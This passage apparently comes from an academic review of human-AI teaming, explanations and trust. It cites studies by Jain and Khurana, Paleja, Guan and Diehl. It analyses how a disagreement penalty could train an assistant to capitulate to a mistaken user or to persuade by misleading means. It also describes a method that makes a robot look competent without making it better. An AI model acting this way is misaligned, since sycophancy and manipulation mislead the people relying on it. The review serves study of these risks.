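Jain and Khurana (2026) propose in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* that people and AI should both revise their models. In their running example, an AI assistant called Lev helps a physics teacher, Dr. Di, whose student Ty keeps misapplying Newton's third law. Lev notices that Ty's diagrams are correct but the verbal explanations are wrong, and asks whether the problem is language, where an ordinary assistant might suggest a worksheet. Lev and Dr. Di test the language hypothesis together, and both update their view of what Ty understands.

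Jain and Khurana sketch an objective for training such an assistant:

J ≈ E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]

The first term is the expected total reward from the task, with later rewards counting for less. The second term penalizes the distance between the assistant's causal beliefs and the person's, and the third penalizes the distance between their goals. The two λs weight the penalties. For example, d_W is above zero if Lev blames language and Dr. Di blames the diagrams, and d_G is above zero if Lev aims for high test scores while she wants deeper understanding.

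A penalty for disagreement can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose Lev is right about Ty and Dr. Di is wrong. The correct help is worth 10 points and the worksheet 6, their disagreement has a distance of 1, and λ_W is 5. If Lev argues its case, it has an even chance of persuading her:

- Lev persuades her: 10 points, no penalty
- Lev fails to persuade her: 6 − 5 = 1 point
- average if Lev argues: 5.5 points
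- Lev adopts her view at once: 6 points

Training would favour giving in, even though arguing gets Ty better help on average (8 points instead of 6). With λ_W at 2, arguing would score 7 and be the better choice. But persuading her would then score well by any means, including misleading ones.

Jain and Khurana anticipate both problems. They say the assistant should keep its own hypotheses and contest beliefs that the evidence contradicts, and they ask how to train for shared understanding without encouraging manipulation. They also acknowledge that nobody can observe the person's beliefs and goals directly, so the distances would have to come from substitutes such as diagrams that both partners draw. Their paper is a research agenda without experimental results, and the formula is only a starting point for answering their questions.

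### Evidence from teams

Explanations have had mixed results in experiments where people work alongside an AI. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) had a person and a robot build a house from 89 objects in Minecraft as quickly as possible. The robot could gather materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could build. The robot used one small decision tree to guess what the person was doing and another to choose how to help.

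In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions about it. They understood the robot's decisions better when they saw explanations, which were either a short phrase about its current decision or the decision trees themselves. In the second, people played with the robot. Novices did better with explanations, but the more detailed kind could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations. Paleja and colleagues think the experts lost more by dividing their attention than they gained in understanding.

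The trees were the robot's actual decision rules, so these explanations were faithful, and people could understand them. The experts' results show that a team can still do worse with such explanations. But the trees were not causal models of the task, and a robot that explained itself only before the game or during pauses might avoid this problem.

The timing and format of explanations also affected trust in an experiment by Edmonds and colleagues (2019). Their robot learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles with safety caps, using a model of the forces on its hand and a grammar of the sequence of actions. People trusted the robot more when it displayed its internal decisions as it worked than when they read a text summary. The parts of the system that contributed most to opening bottles were not necessarily the ones whose explanations best promoted trust, so a designer who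 chose explanations for their effect on trust could end up showing people the less important part of how the robot works.

*The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork* (Guan, 2024) tested what happens when an agent tells people how much it trusts them. Forty people played a seven-minute rescue game with an agent that rated its trust in them from 0 to 1, starting at 0.7. A prompt reply added 0.05 and a correct report of a victim or an obstacle added 0.1, while slow replies, ignored requests and false reports each subtracted 0.1. Above 0.5, the agent asked for help with most jobs. At 0.3 or below, it worked alone where it could and stopped asking for help.

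Half the players received messages that explained the agent's behaviour by its trust, for example that it would continue searching because its trust value was low, and the other half received similar messages without this reason. The explanations made no significant difference to players' trust in the agent, their satisfaction with its messages or the team's score. On a scale from 0 to 7, trust in the agent's abilities averaged 5.61 with the explanations and 5.35 without them. Guan chose the number of players to detect a large effect, so a small benefit remains possible. Some messages to the second group also mentioned the agent's current trust value, which made the two groups more alike.

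In Guan's pilot study, the agent's trust in its teammates originally started at 0.5, and beginners who missed its first few requests soon lost that trust. The agent then asked them for less, which gave them fewer chances to win it back. An AI that avoids people it doubts can go on doubting them because it stops collecting evidence. Starting at 0.7 made this less likely, but occasionally asking a doubted teammate for help with something unimportant would address the cause.

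### Sharing beliefs without earning trust

Partners who share a causal model may trust each other more than they should, because they can share a mistake. Suppose the engine has either a blocked pipe or a faulty thermostat, and Daniel and the robot each identify the right cause 80% of the time. If they judge independently, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the robot learned its causal model from Daniel, or has just persuaded him to adopt its own, they will always agree but still be right only 80% of the time. Their agreement would feel like confirmation but add no evidence. Disagreement is useful because it gives them a reason to check the pipe.

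Partners can also agree on every cause and still want different things. Suppose Daniel and the robot both know that flushing the cooling system will keep the engine running for a day, while a new thermostat will last for years but delay the ship. If the owner has told the robot to keep to the timetable, it will recommend the flush, but Daniel may care more about avoiding a breakdown at sea. He would be unwise to rely on the recommendation just because the robot's causal model matches his own. The shopping and table-clearing experiments could not reveal this problem, because both assume that the person and the robot share a goal. Nirenburg, Ferguson and McShane demand that agents explain their own attitudes, which would help here if the attitude the robot states is the one that guides it.

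If an AI has a model of what makes a person trust it, it can use that model to influence her. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a causal model of how a guide robot's movements affect people's opinion of its competence. When the model predicts a low opinion, a search finds the smallest change in movement that should raise it. In an online study, these changes raised the ratings of poorly rated behaviour by 83%.

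Some of these changes may make the robot a better guide, since a robot that turns towards its destination is easier to follow. But the method searches for movements that look competent, so a company could use it to make a robot look surer of its route without improving its navigation. That would raise trust while leaving trustworthiness unchanged, which is the reverse of the test that Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues proposed for warranted trust.

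To help a person, a robot needs much the same model of her that it would need to manipulate her, so limiting what it knows would also make it a worse teammate. Letting her inspect and correct the model is more promising. In a planned study by Centeio Jorge and colleagues, people can edit the agent's record of which tasks they are willing to do. Openness also helps distinguish honest influence from manipulation. If the robot warns her that it usually drops glasses, the warning still works when she knows why the robot gave it, but dropping bottles to frighten her stops working once she learns it was deliberate.
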